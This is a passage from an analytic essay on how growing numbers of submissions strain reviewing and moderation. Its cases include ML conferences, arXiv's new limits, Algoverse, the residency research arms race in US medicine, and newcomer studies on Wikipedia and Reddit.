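Inconsistent decisions can also increase the number of submissions. If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance on each submission, it has a 58% chance of getting in within three attempts. A beginner with a weak paper therefore has the same reason to resubmit as an expert whose paper was rejected by chance, and each attempt requires another set of reviewers.

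### Did growth lower standards?

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that the field had developed four bad habits. Authors presented speculation as explanation. They credited a new design for gains that came from something else, such as more careful tuning of settings. They added mathematics that impressed readers without clarifying anything, and they used words loosely, for example by giving technical results names that suggested human abilities.

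One of their examples of the second habit concerned language models. When other researchers tuned an older design, the LSTM, as carefully as newer designs, it matched or outperformed them, so several published improvements had come from tuning rather than the new designs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar mistake in early tests of sparse autoencoders.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that the causes included the field's rapid growth, bad incentives, and complacency after a run of successes. They thought growth would weaken reviewing by raising the number of papers per reviewer and lowering the share of reviewers with experience. Inexperienced reviewers might demand a new architecture where a simple method would do, or miss subtle problems. Overworked experts might fall back on a checklist, which favours formulaic papers over ambitious ones.

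Lipton and Steinhardt were much less sure that newcomers were to blame. New authors might be more likely to misuse a term because they didn't know its history, but experienced researchers did the same things. To protect junior authors, Lipton and Steinhardt took nearly all their examples from established researchers or from their own work. They considered the community's growth good overall. They also noted that Drew McDermott had complained about wishful terminology in AI research as early as 1976, when the field was tiny.

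Their considerate choice of examples means the paper can't show whether the habits were more common among newcomers. It also doesn't compare papers from before and after the growth. NeurIPS's figures support only part of the account of reviewing. The number of reviewers per paper held up, but the chairs' description suggests that reviewers became less experienced.

A better test would have experts check for the four habits in random papers from 2012 and 2018 by first-time and established authors, with names and dates hidden. Checking whether each paper had tested its components separately would take much longer than reading the abstract.

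Lipton and Steinhardt proposed, among other remedies, that reviewers favor a simple idea reported with its failures over a bundle of untested additions that gave the same improvement. NeurIPS took a step in this direction in 2026. According to Voss, authors now choose a contribution type, such as a negative result or infrastructure, and reviewers judge the paper's novelty by the standards of that type. This should help beginners with negative results.

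### Papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors

ICLR has published unusually direct evidence about newcomers' papers. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review. Reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

With 20,000 submissions, this group would be about 4,000 papers, of which 3,000 went to reviewers. If reviewers accepted 30% of papers with a committee member (an assumed figure), they accepted about 450 of the 3,000. The conference would have lost all 450 if it had excluded the group, and the organisers describe many of the papers as excellent. But for each paper they accepted, reviewers had to read about twice as many from this group as from papers with a committee member.

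ICLR reviewers don't see authors' names, which makes this comparison fairer than one based on karma. It is still imperfect, because some of these authors were established researchers from other fields, or were qualified to review but didn't serve that year. The reviewers were also presumably about as inconsistent as NeurIPS's. Inconsistent reviewing would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so the true gap in quality may be wider than the gap in acceptance rates.

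For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, only one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The organisers said they wanted to keep the conference open to newcomers while saving reviewers' attention for work likely to matter. About 40% of the 2026 submissions with no reviewer among their authors came from people who had submitted several such papers.

The organisers acknowledge that the first limit can hurt established researchers whose earlier papers appeared in other fields, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that careless reviewers rejected. The limit also gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or give away a place on the author list. It favours newcomers with a well-connected mentor, who can avoid it honestly, over equally good newcomers who work alone.

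Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers in 2026, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. The organisers found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worried that a lower limit would harm students in large laboratories, who can't always control which papers their supervisor joins.

Submissions tripled despite the limits on papers per author. They might have grown even more without the limits, but the limits don't restrict the number of authors. If 10,000 people who have never published at a major conference each generate one paper, all 10,000 papers comply.

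### Algoverse

Algoverse shows how much one organisation can add to the total. Kevin Zhu founded it soon after finishing a computer science degree at the University of California, Berkeley. It mentors university students and many high school students through research projects. MATS pays its fellows a stipend, whereas Algoverse charges $3,325 for a 12-week programme that includes help with submitting to conferences, according to Briefly's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say*.

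Algoverse (2025) announced in October that 230 of its students had 60 papers accepted at NeurIPS, with more expected. The number had grown by December, when Zhu claimed 113 papers for the year, 89 of which would be presented at the conference that week, according to GHLL's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025), a repost of a Guardian article. The projects included finding nomadic herders, assessing skin lesions and translating dialects.

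Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had drawn attention to these figures on LinkedIn. According to Futurism, he wrote that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year, let alone help write them. He told the Guardian he was fairly convinced that the whole thing was "just vibe coding", meaning that AI had done the work. He also said he now advised his students to stay out of AI research because nobody could keep up or be thoughtful.

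Zhu answered that the papers were team efforts and that he had supervised them. He said that, at a minimum, he helped review the methods and experimental design in proposals, then read and commented on full drafts. He said the teams sometimes used language models to copy-edit or clarify the text.

His account is arithmetically possible. If he had spent a normal 2,000-hour working year on nothing else, he could have given each paper nearly 18 hours. That is enough to read and comment on a draft, but it isn't much for a named author, and he was also running a company. Farid's argument is strong on this point but weaker as a criticism of the papers themselves, because a team of four students can do a sound small project even if their supervisor contributes little.

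NeurIPS reviewers accepted these papers, but acceptance means less than Algoverse's announcement implies. In the LessWrong comment *If one program gives off feelings, shouldn't be the whole provider*, a user who had been looking into AI safety programmes called Algoverse "pay-to-play" and said its customers had roughly a 70% chance of publishing at a NeurIPS workshop. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, usually with lighter reviewing and a much higher acceptance rate. A workshop paper is a reasonable achievement for a 17-year-old, but an admissions officer may not know how it differs from a main-conference paper.

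A commenter noted that one co-author was on 10 of the 223 papers at a 2025 workshop, or about 4.5%, in reply to someone who had apparently dismissed the programme's output as negligible. That share matters to the workshop's organisers, even if 89 papers are few compared with the thousands at the whole event. The commenter also couldn't find any published expectations or results for Coefficient Giving's grant to Algoverse.

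Nobody in this dispute compared the Algoverse papers with similar ones. Someone could do so fairly easily by asking experienced readers to assess 30 Algoverse papers and 30 others from the same workshops, with the names removed, and by checking whether each paper's code produces the reported results.

ICLR's limits would have reduced the number of papers listing Zhu as an author, but perhaps not the number sent to reviewers. With a cap of 20, he would have had to leave his name off the rest, but each new team of students could still have submitted one paper of its own.

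### arXiv's restrictions

A paper that a conference rejects can still reach readers through arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post work before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a proper piece of research on a suitable subject, but they don't peer-review it. In one year, arXiv tightened its rules four times.

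| Start | Rule | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first | Beginners whose first project is a survey of the literature |
| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field | People without contacts |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for unchecked LLM output | Co-authors who trusted whoever wrote the text |
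| October 2026 | Two submissions a month for each submitter | People who submit on behalf of a group |

The first restriction was a response to low-effort articles written with LLMs. An LLM can summarise 70 papers in minutes, while an experimental paper needs at least some results. The Decoder notes that the rule was technically not new, because moderators had only ever accepted reviews and position papers at their discretion, and that it did not affect ordinary research on AI's social effects. Still, it removed a common way for newcomers to contribute. The interpretability researcher who failed to become an Alignment Forum member had started with such a review.

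Before January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or institute was enough for a first submission to arXiv. First-time submitters now need an endorsement. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Library Learning Space (2026) that the rule was meant to stop a rising number of fraudulent papers. It applies even to professors who have never posted in the section they are submitting to. Members of a training programme can usually get an endorsement from a mentor, but someone working alone has to persuade a stranger.

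For a one-year ban, moderators need "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, explained in a statement quoted by 404 Media that after such a mistake "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, some authors must get work through peer review before they can post it, typically three times, according to CERN Courier (2026).

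Economist Writing Every Day quotes Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, as saying the penalties were largely meant to stop "n00bs and bad actors" from repeatedly submitting rejected material. He groups careless beginners with cheats because both create the same work for moderators. A student who didn't know that a model could invent references may deserve a warning rather than a year's ban, though checking that a reference exists takes only minutes.

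All co-authors are normally responsible for the whole text, so one person's carelessness can get the others banned from arXiv for a year. For teams of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish the person responsible. It also exempts people who were listed as co-authors without their consent.

Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted they could be enforced at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools are useful only briefly, because the models change and authors adapt. A dishonest author can also delete the leftover notes, check that the references exist, and still submit invented results. The bans are therefore better at catching carelessness than weak findings.

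These measures didn't stop the growth in arXiv submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris presents the new cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably write.

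Moderators could already restrict individual authors, but now the same limit applies to everyone. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up much of the moderators' time, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks. Many of these papers had little content or were pieces of a single study split across several papers.

The cap should affect beginners less than the endorsement rule does, since few of them finish more than two papers a month. But rejected submissions count towards it, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out, so somebody who submits to the wrong section may lose half their monthly allowance. The cap also applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so it restricts prolific solo authors more than groups, whose members can share the uploading, as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do.

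Total submissions did not fall in the cap's first month. The server received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Growth over the previous two years averaged nearly 3% a month. This may be an early sign of slower growth, but submissions vary with the academic calendar, and one month is very little evidence.

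The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap helps moderators. If the cap keeps out a few hundred very bad papers while a thousand ordinary ones arrive, the total will rise, but the moderators' work may still get easier. Better measures would be support tickets per submission, the share of papers that moderators hold back, and the delay before a sound paper appears.

### Asking authors to explain their work

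AI systems can now solve major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so a paper can be correct and important even if its authors don't understand it. The organisers of STOC 2027 designed their rules with this in mind. Their 99-member committee worried that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

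Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Names and papers are public, and the organisers hope that having to stand behind their work from the start will discourage authors from rushing in unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose it. STOC asks whether a person can explain the result, rather than whether a person wrote the words, as LessWrong does.

The STOC instructions require every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

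Some evidence suggests that such a test would catch people. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the ICML study of novice reviewers, invited the researchers behind ten papers to discuss their work. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) was about to reject the papers without review. TMLR reports that most of the researchers couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. The result shows that a conversation can reveal gaps in understanding that aren't apparent from a well-written paper. It doesn't show how common the problem is among ordinary submissions, because editors had already picked these papers out as weak. TMLR has also introduced yearly quotas for authors.

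STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665, slightly above that range and more than twice the old level. If the committee divided the papers equally, each member would be responsible for about 17. If each paper needed three reviews and nobody outside the committee helped, each member would write about 50 reviews.

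The rules didn't keep STOC at its former size. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew less in the same cycle, by 50% and 66%. STOC's rules may still have slowed its growth, because its deadline came later, in November, and AI tools were improving quickly. The limit of five papers per author was unlikely to reduce total submissions much if most people submit one or two.

The video may help more with quality than with volume. Watching all the videos would take about 700 hours, and people who speak English as a second language or are very nervous on camera could do badly despite understanding every step of the proof. Public names may also hurt newcomers, since reviewers short of time can rely on an author's reputation. However, STOC's call for papers allows authors to ask the chair for an exception.

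A strict reading of the video rule could also keep a true and important theorem out of the conference because its authors explained it badly. The loss would be limited, because the paper is already public and other people can study it. A place at the conference mainly gives authors a chance to teach their result, and authors who don't understand it can't teach it well.

Anyone could use the list of names to look up which authors had published in theoretical computer science before, and so find out how many of the additional papers came from newcomers. After the committee announces its decisions on 1 February 2027, the organisers could compare acceptance rates for new and established authors and report how often reviewers rejected a paper because of its video.

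## Medical students who publish to win residency places

Like the high school students at Algoverse, medical students in the United States can publish to strengthen an application, in their case for a first hospital job. The record of how medical students have responded goes back much further. The average student who won a place in neurosurgery listed 7.8 pieces of research in 2009 and 37.4 in 2024.

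### How the match works

To practise a specialty in the United States, a new doctor trains in a hospital for several years as a resident. Final-year students apply to residency programmes, interview at some of them and rank the ones they like. The programmes rank the applicants, and the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) uses an algorithm to match applicants with programmes. In 2026, over 53,000 people registered for more than 44,000 positions (NRMP, 2026).

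About 89% of final-year students at American schools that award the MD got into their first-choice specialty that year, according to NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026). The rate was 99% in paediatrics but only 63% in dermatology, and almost as low in plastic surgery, orthopaedics and neurosurgery.

Many residency programmes receive more than 100 applications for each position, so they need a quick way to sort them. One way was to use scores from Step 1, the first part of the medical licensing examination. But Step 1 tests taken since 26 January 2022 have been marked only pass or fail, though Step 2 still has a numerical score (NRMP, *Charting Outcomes*, 2024). *Publish or Perish* (Elliott and Carmody, 2023) cites a national survey in which 41% of programme directors expected research to matter more after the change. In another survey, 60% of medical students planned to spend on research some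 of the time they would have used to study for Step 1.

In almost every specialty, students who get a place list more research than those who don't. Across all specialties combined, students who miss their first choice list slightly more, with 11.0 items against 10.0 in 2024, because they applied disproportionately to specialties where everyone lists a lot. In neurosurgery, even unsuccessful applicants averaged 31.8 items.

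*Arms race control score*, by Soliman, Mullin and colleagues, calls the total number of publications the strongest predictor of success in neurosurgery. Publications may not cause that success, since a student with 40 of them probably also has a well-known mentor who can write a recommendation. But an applicant can't safely assume that publications don't matter.

### How the numbers grew

The table gives the average number of abstracts, presentations and publications that successful applicants listed. The figures for individual specialties up to 2022 come from Elliott and Carmody. The overall averages come from NRMP's *Charting Outcomes in the Match for U.S. Allopathic Seniors, 2016* and the 2022 and 2024 editions of *Charting Outcomes in the Match*.

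| Specialty | 2009 | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialties | – | 4.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Neurosurgery | 7.8 | 13.4 | 25.5 | 37.4 |
| Plastic surgery | 8.2 | 11.9 | 28.4 | 34.7 |
| Dermatology | 7.2 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 23.8 |
| Internal medicine | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Family medicine | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The growth began long before Step 1 became pass or fail, so the exam change can't be the main cause, though it may have sped up the growth. The overall average rose by about 19% every two years from 2016 to 2022, then by 27% from 2022 to 2024. Nearly all the students in the 2022 match had a Step 1 score, compared with 13% of those in 2024.

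These counts overstate the number of research projects. A student might list one project four times, as a poster at the medical school's research day, a conference talk, a published conference abstract and a journal article. If three students share the work and each list all four items, the project appears 12 times across their applications.

For 2026, NRMP asked about the three kinds of output separately. Successful applicants reported these averages:

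| Specialty | Abstracts | Presentations | Publications | Median publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | 13.3 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Plastic surgery | 12.3 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Dermatology | 5.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 9.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 | 7 |
| Internal medicine | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Family medicine | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1 |

The row totals aren't comparable with the 2024 figures, because people may remember more when asked three questions than when asked one. But the table does show that peer-reviewed publications make up only 27 to 36% of the items in the four most competitive specialties listed, and these publications include case reports (descriptions of individual patients) and book chapters.

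The medians are lower than the averages because a few students report very large numbers of publications. One successful applicant in neurology claimed 108, while the typical successful applicant had 3. A student who compares herself with the average may think she is behind when she isn't, and start another project.

### What the students produce

*The Research Arms Race in Residency Selection* (2025) reports that the number of student-authored articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research, rose sevenfold in a decade. It was published on The Sheriff of Sodium, the blog of Bryan Carmody, who also co-wrote *Publish or Perish*, so much of the case against publishing to win residency places comes from one critic.

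Carmody finds little sign that quality has improved. Strong study designs have not become more common, and about a quarter of student articles have no citations. He describes many of the rest as surveys that few people answered, case series from a single department, or small offshoots of a mentor's project. In 2022, about 15% of student articles appeared in journals that charge authors a compulsory fee, up from 3 or 4% in 2012.

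Elliott and Carmody's article cites a 2013 analysis by Wickramasinghe and colleagues in which a much higher share of student articles, 59%, had no citations. Most of the articles were reviews or case reports. The two figures don't show a trend, because they come from different periods and recent articles have had less time to collect citations. Neither comes with the equivalent figure for articles by the students' supervisors. If a fifth of those also go uncited, a quarter for students is only slightly worse.

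There is better evidence that counting publications encourages dishonesty. Carmody cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which 20% of orthopaedic applicants had misrepresented their publications. Some had moved their name up the author list or changed the journal, and others had claimed nonexistent articles. Applicants also list "ghost publications", which nobody can find later. Many are probably projects that students abandoned after applying, but some may be inventions. NRMP's 2024 edition notes that most programmes probably don't check.

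An opinion piece on Doximity, a professional network for doctors, cites two studies, by Donley and colleagues and by Gutowski and colleagues, which found that people with more first-author articles in medical school also had more during residency. This is useful to a programme that wants residents who publish, but it doesn't show that they will go on to research careers, because residents may also be publishing to win their next post. Carmody thinks most students stop doing research as soon as it is no longer required. Elliott and Carmody also report that research in medical school doesn't correlate with later clinical performance, which is what most patients would care about.

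### Is the research worth the trouble?

In 1915 a second-year medical student named Jay McLean wanted to train as a surgeon at Johns Hopkins. To prove himself, he joined the laboratory of William Howell, who asked him to look for substances that make blood clot. He found some, and also one that prevents clotting. It became known as heparin and is still an important drug. McLean got his place at Johns Hopkins and published very little afterwards.

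Carmody uses this story to make the best case for the system he criticises. Students will always compete for the most desirable places, and a research project occasionally helps someone else, whereas a few more points on an exam do not. Students may also learn to read medical studies critically, meet a mentor who will vouch for them, or discover that they like research. This resembles the case for bringing more newcomers into alignment.

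Elliott and Carmody doubt that many students could repeat McLean's success today, because modern biomedical research requires complex techniques and long experience. A student who joins a serious project might still contribute to something important. The pressure to accumulate publications discourages this, since a student could write several case reports in the time one good experiment takes.

This research takes up supervisors' time as well as students'. The 2024 figures cover about 13,800 students who reported an average of 10.2 items each, or roughly 140,000 items. If a supervisor spent one hour on each item, the total would equal a year of full-time work for 70 people. Students who share projects list some of the same items, which would lower that total, but many articles need far more than an hour. A growing number of students also add a year to medical school to do research.

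Research opportunities are also unequal. Elliott and Carmody cite differences in publication counts by sex, race and the rank of the medical school, and argue that famous schools give students easier access to mentors and projects. A long publication list may help a particular applicant from a less famous school catch up, as some hope, but students at richer schools can respond by publishing more.

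### Limiting what applicants can list

Elliott and Carmody propose letting each applicant list only three to five items. Suppose an orthopaedic programme has 500 applicants, each with the 2024 average of 23.8 items. Selectors would need almost 200 hours to spend one minute on each item, but only 25 hours if applicants could list just three. They could then spend longer on each item, so applicants would have more reason to produce one good study. Unlike arXiv's cap on submissions, this limit would let people publish as much as they liked, but they would get credit for only a few items.

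Some students agreed that there was a problem but objected to the proposal. In *Better Solutions Are Needed to End the Research Arms Race* (2024), Bohler and a fellow student called the limit misguided, because students would keep chasing publications as long as programme directors valued them. They acknowledged the irony that their letter would count as a publication. Another reply, *Reporting Limitations Misses the Mark to Reshape the Residency "Research Arms Race"*, blamed weak research training, flawed methods and inadequate peer review, none of which a limit would fix. Both objections have some force, but a limit would directly reduce the reward for a tenth case report, even if directors valued research as much as before.

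Nobody has tried this limit nationally, but one change came close to a trial. From the 2023–24 season, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the application system most specialties use, let applicants list only ten "experiences" (research roles, jobs and volunteering) but any number of publications. NRMP's averages for successful applicants show what happened.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
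|---|---|---|
| Research roles | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Jobs | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Volunteering | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| All experiences (limited to ten from 2024) | 16.0 | 10.1 |
| Abstracts, presentations and publications (no limit) | 7.9 | 10.0 |

The limit shortened the list it applied to, while the unlimited list kept growing. Students may have done just as much volunteering and left some of it out, so the figures don't show that a limit changes how people spend their time. But they are some evidence that limiting one part of an application can leave publications as the easiest way to stand out.

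The limit also makes it harder to study the effects of the exam change. *Changes in research productivity metrics among residency applicants* compared applicants from 2020 to 2022 with those from 2025 across 23 specialties. The later applicants listed an average of 1.69 fewer research experiences but significantly more outputs. AMA's *Does medical student research outweigh other experiences in the Match?* reports that first-year residents' research outputs rose by up to nearly 20%, while their work and volunteer experiences fell. The exam change may explain some of the extra outputs, but the limit of ten probably explains much of the fall in experiences.

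For the 2027 cycle the AAMC chose a milder reform. According to its *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS® Application Season*, applicants can mark up to three pieces of research as most meaningful and group related items, but can still list as many as they like. Grouping should make it easier to see when four items came from one project. Murphy (2026) warns in *What ERAS application changes could mean for future Match cycles* that the new format may also lead programmes to give peer-reviewed articles more weight. Students might then produce fewer posters and even more articles.

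Carmody also suggests linking every listed item to its full text, which would make false claims riskier and the work easier to read. Pazooki (2026), writing on an orthopaedic journal's blog, argues that changing the form won't be enough and that programmes need to work out what they value in an applicant. A programme that mainly wants good surgeons could tell applicants that a fifth publication won't help them. Students would have to believe this, though, and they can check it against who got in last year.

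### How fellowship applicants differ

MATS makes offers to about one in 18 applicants, and someone who posts a write-up to stand out among them is in a similar position to a medical student who publishes to win a residency place. Each round has a fixed number of places, so if every applicant publishes twice as much, the same number get in and forum readers have more to sort through.

Journal editors and reviewers usually vet medical students' articles, which should stop some of the worst work, although some journals will publish almost anything for a fee. A forum post may get only a quick check from a moderator. But a post on LessWrong is free to read and easy to find, so a selector can judge it directly, and an applicant would find it hard to claim one that doesn't exist.

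The two groups also want different careers. Most medical students want to treat patients, so a weak article does little harm to their later careers. Fellowship applicants mostly want research jobs, and they have more reason to be careful because future employers may read their early work. They are also more likely to become reviewers themselves, which would help make up for the time that experienced people spend on them, whereas a surgeon who gives up research probably won't review.

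Fellowships can still create the same problem if they reward the number of write-ups. They could avoid much of it by asking applicants for their best project and reading it. Reading 2,200 projects at 20 minutes each would take about 730 hours, so a programme of MATS's size would probably need to shortlist applicants first. If it shortlisted them by counting posts, applicants would have the same reason as medical students to split one project into four posts.

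## Wikipedia and Reddit after sudden growth

Hardly anyone edits Wikipedia or posts horror stories on Reddit to get a job, so newcomers there have less reason than medical students to produce work in bulk. Both sites have still taken in far more newcomers than their established members could teach, and researchers have better data on the results than anyone has for the alignment forums. Many well-meaning newcomers left Wikipedia after it tightened its defences, while ten Reddit communities showed few signs of lasting damage after a sudden inflow.

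### Newcomers to Wikipedia, 2001 to 2011

The English Wikipedia grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began to lose them. Later arrivals may have been less committed than early ones. To test this, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia editors reviewed each newcomer's first editing session without seeing the date. They put each newcomer in one of four categories: a vandal, someone doing damage for fun, someone acting in good faith but unproductively, or "golden", meaning valuable.

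The raters often disagreed about the exact category, so the study merged the top two into "desirable" newcomers. On that simpler question, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's. The desirable share fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. Over the following year, two other things changed sharply:

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
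|---|---|---|
| Another editor undid at least one of their first edits | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so 18.2% is roughly 14 newcomers. But retention didn't recover in later years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Because the categories were merged, the desirable share would stay the same even if well-meaning newcomers who contributed nothing useful replaced valuable ones. This matters for alignment forums, where nearly every beginner means well and critics complain about work that adds nothing.

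### Why the study blames the defences

Halfaker and colleagues blame much of the decline in Wikipedia's editors on the site's response to growth, because newcomers' quality had levelled off about a year before the decline began, while established editors were rejecting three times as many good newcomers. In a statistical model of 1,708 desirable newcomers, those who had an early edit undone had about 40% lower odds of staying. Most rejections seemed to the raters to come from misunderstandings about the site's norms.

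Software made rejection faster and less personal. One program, Huggle, let an editor approve or reject a change with a single click. Among desirable newcomers whose edits were undone, the share rejected with such tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010. When newcomers asked about a rejection on an article's discussion page, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who had undone the change by hand. In the model, rejection by a tool was also associated with a further fall in retention, but the estimate was imprecise, and the extra reduction in the odds of staying could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

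The study criticizes the tools for offering only a choice between accepting and rejecting a contribution, when an experienced editor could also rewrite a clumsy one. It doesn't recommend scrapping the tools, since Wikipedia's quality would probably suffer without them.

The figures also suggest that undone edits were only part of the problem. Even if every newcomer who had an early edit undone had left, and everyone else had stayed at the same rate in both years, the rise in rejection would have cut retention from 25.6% to 22.3%, about a quarter of the actual fall. Deleted articles, later rejections and automated warnings could explain some of the rest. There is good evidence that rejection drives away useful newcomers, but weaker evidence that it caused most of Wikipedia's decline.

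### Later evidence on barriers

Similar declines have happened on other wikis. Community Data Science's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) reports the same analysis of 769 wikis hosted by Wikia. They tended to grow, level off and shrink at similar ages but in different calendar years, so the arrival of Facebook or smartphones probably didn't cause the declines. Newcomers again faced more rejection and stayed less often. The wikis had too few bots for the analysis to test the effect of automated tools.

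*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly required contributors to log in. Poor contributions fell, but good ones fell by much more, according to Community Data Science's summary of the paper. Some of the loss came from people who already had accounts, apparently because there were fewer clumsy edits by others to prompt them to contribute.

Site managers can easily miss the loss of good contributions. Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, reports that Hill's team checked one fan site whose manager was proud of its new restrictions. The restrictions had stopped more than 70% of bad content, but good content had also fallen by 20 to 40%, and nobody in the community knew. If the site had been getting 1,000 good contributions and 100 bad ones a month (invented numbers), it would have lost 200 to 400 good contributions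 while blocking more than 70 bad ones. Most submissions to LessWrong's moderators may be weak, in which case the same percentages would mean far fewer good contributions lost for each bad one blocked.

In a six-month trial that began in September 2017, the English Wikipedia required people to have ten edits and a four-day-old account before they could create an article directly. Kudpung (2018), in *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, reports the Wikimedia Foundation's findings that the trial reduced unsuitable articles and had no apparent effect on how active new users were or whether they stayed. Newcomers could still edit existing articles and submit drafts for review, but the drafts piled up as reviewers struggled to keep pace. Asking for a draft may discourage people less than deleting their published work, but it still takes reviewers' time.

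Help from experienced members has a mixed record. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described the tutorial The Wikipedia Adventure as "beloved but ineffective". A controlled experiment found that the Teahouse, a welcome space, kept more newcomers, but other researchers suspect the result is a false positive because the study made many comparisons. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found that a reply from a mentor led newcomers to edit more.

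The mentorship study also found a problem with counting people who have had any edit undone, as Halfaker and colleagues did. People who edit more are more likely to have at least one edit rejected, even if their edits are equally good. Halfaker and colleagues adjusted their 2012 model for the number of edits in the first session, so this objection applies more to their simple percentages than to their estimate of the effect on retention.

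### Ten Reddit communities

Internet users have long feared that newcomers will ruin a community. Regulars on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, complained every September about new university students. After America Online gave its customers access to Usenet in the early 1990s, the regulars spoke of an "Eternal September".

Reddit, a site of thousands of communities on particular subjects, provided a good test of this fear. Its administrators sometimes added a community to the default list, which every new Reddit user joined automatically. Because the administrators chose the date, a change straight afterwards is unlikely to have the same cause as the growth. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed over 45 million comments from ten communities that joined the list in 2013 or 2014. It compared the year before each community joined with the first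 six months afterwards and the year after that.

| Change from the year before | First six months | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Share of comments containing a complaint | −0.11 percentage points | −0.10 percentage points |
| Difference in topics from the rest of Reddit | No clear change | No clear change |

The researchers found complaints by searching for phrases such as "shitpost" and "troll post". To track topics, they compared each community's vocabulary with a random sample of comments from across Reddit. Scores dipped and then recovered, complaints became slightly rarer, and the communities kept to their own topics.

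This is good evidence that a huge inflow doesn't have to ruin a community, but weaker evidence that quality improved. Scores also rose steadily in Facepalm, a community that wasn't on the default list, so the later gain may reflect a wider trend. Newcomers could vote, and the study didn't separate their votes from those of existing members, who may have been unhappy but outnumbered. Reddit chose which communities to promote and may have picked ones that could cope.

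Average scores were 0.61 points higher in months when moderators deleted more than about a tenth of comments. The paper also says strong moderation kept complaints low, but its estimate of that effect wasn't statistically significant.

As the number of commenters grew, they commented on a smaller share of the posts, which should worry new authors. A community can therefore have a healthy average score while fewer of its posts get discussed.

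Short bursts of attention can also create a lot of work. *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,306 posts that reached Reddit's front page. Compared with other posts from the same communities, these drew 70 times as many newcomers, 45 times as many comments and 42 times as many removed comments. The effects on the community lasted about 12 hours, and less where moderation was stricter. Moderators seem to have removed about the same share of comments as on other posts, but *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) found that undesirable activity made up a larger share of the activity on posts that ranked higher on the front page.

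How people find a community also affects how well they fit in. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) followed a Reddit conspiracy forum through the arrest and death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. People who found the forum around the time of the arrest came to write most like its core members and stayed longest. Those who arrived after his death, when Reddit's home page featured the forum, kept writing differently from the core members, whose own language hardly changed. This fits the LessWrong moderators' suspicion that people who come through the news suit a site less well, but gives less support to the fear that they will change it.

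### What NoSleep's moderators did

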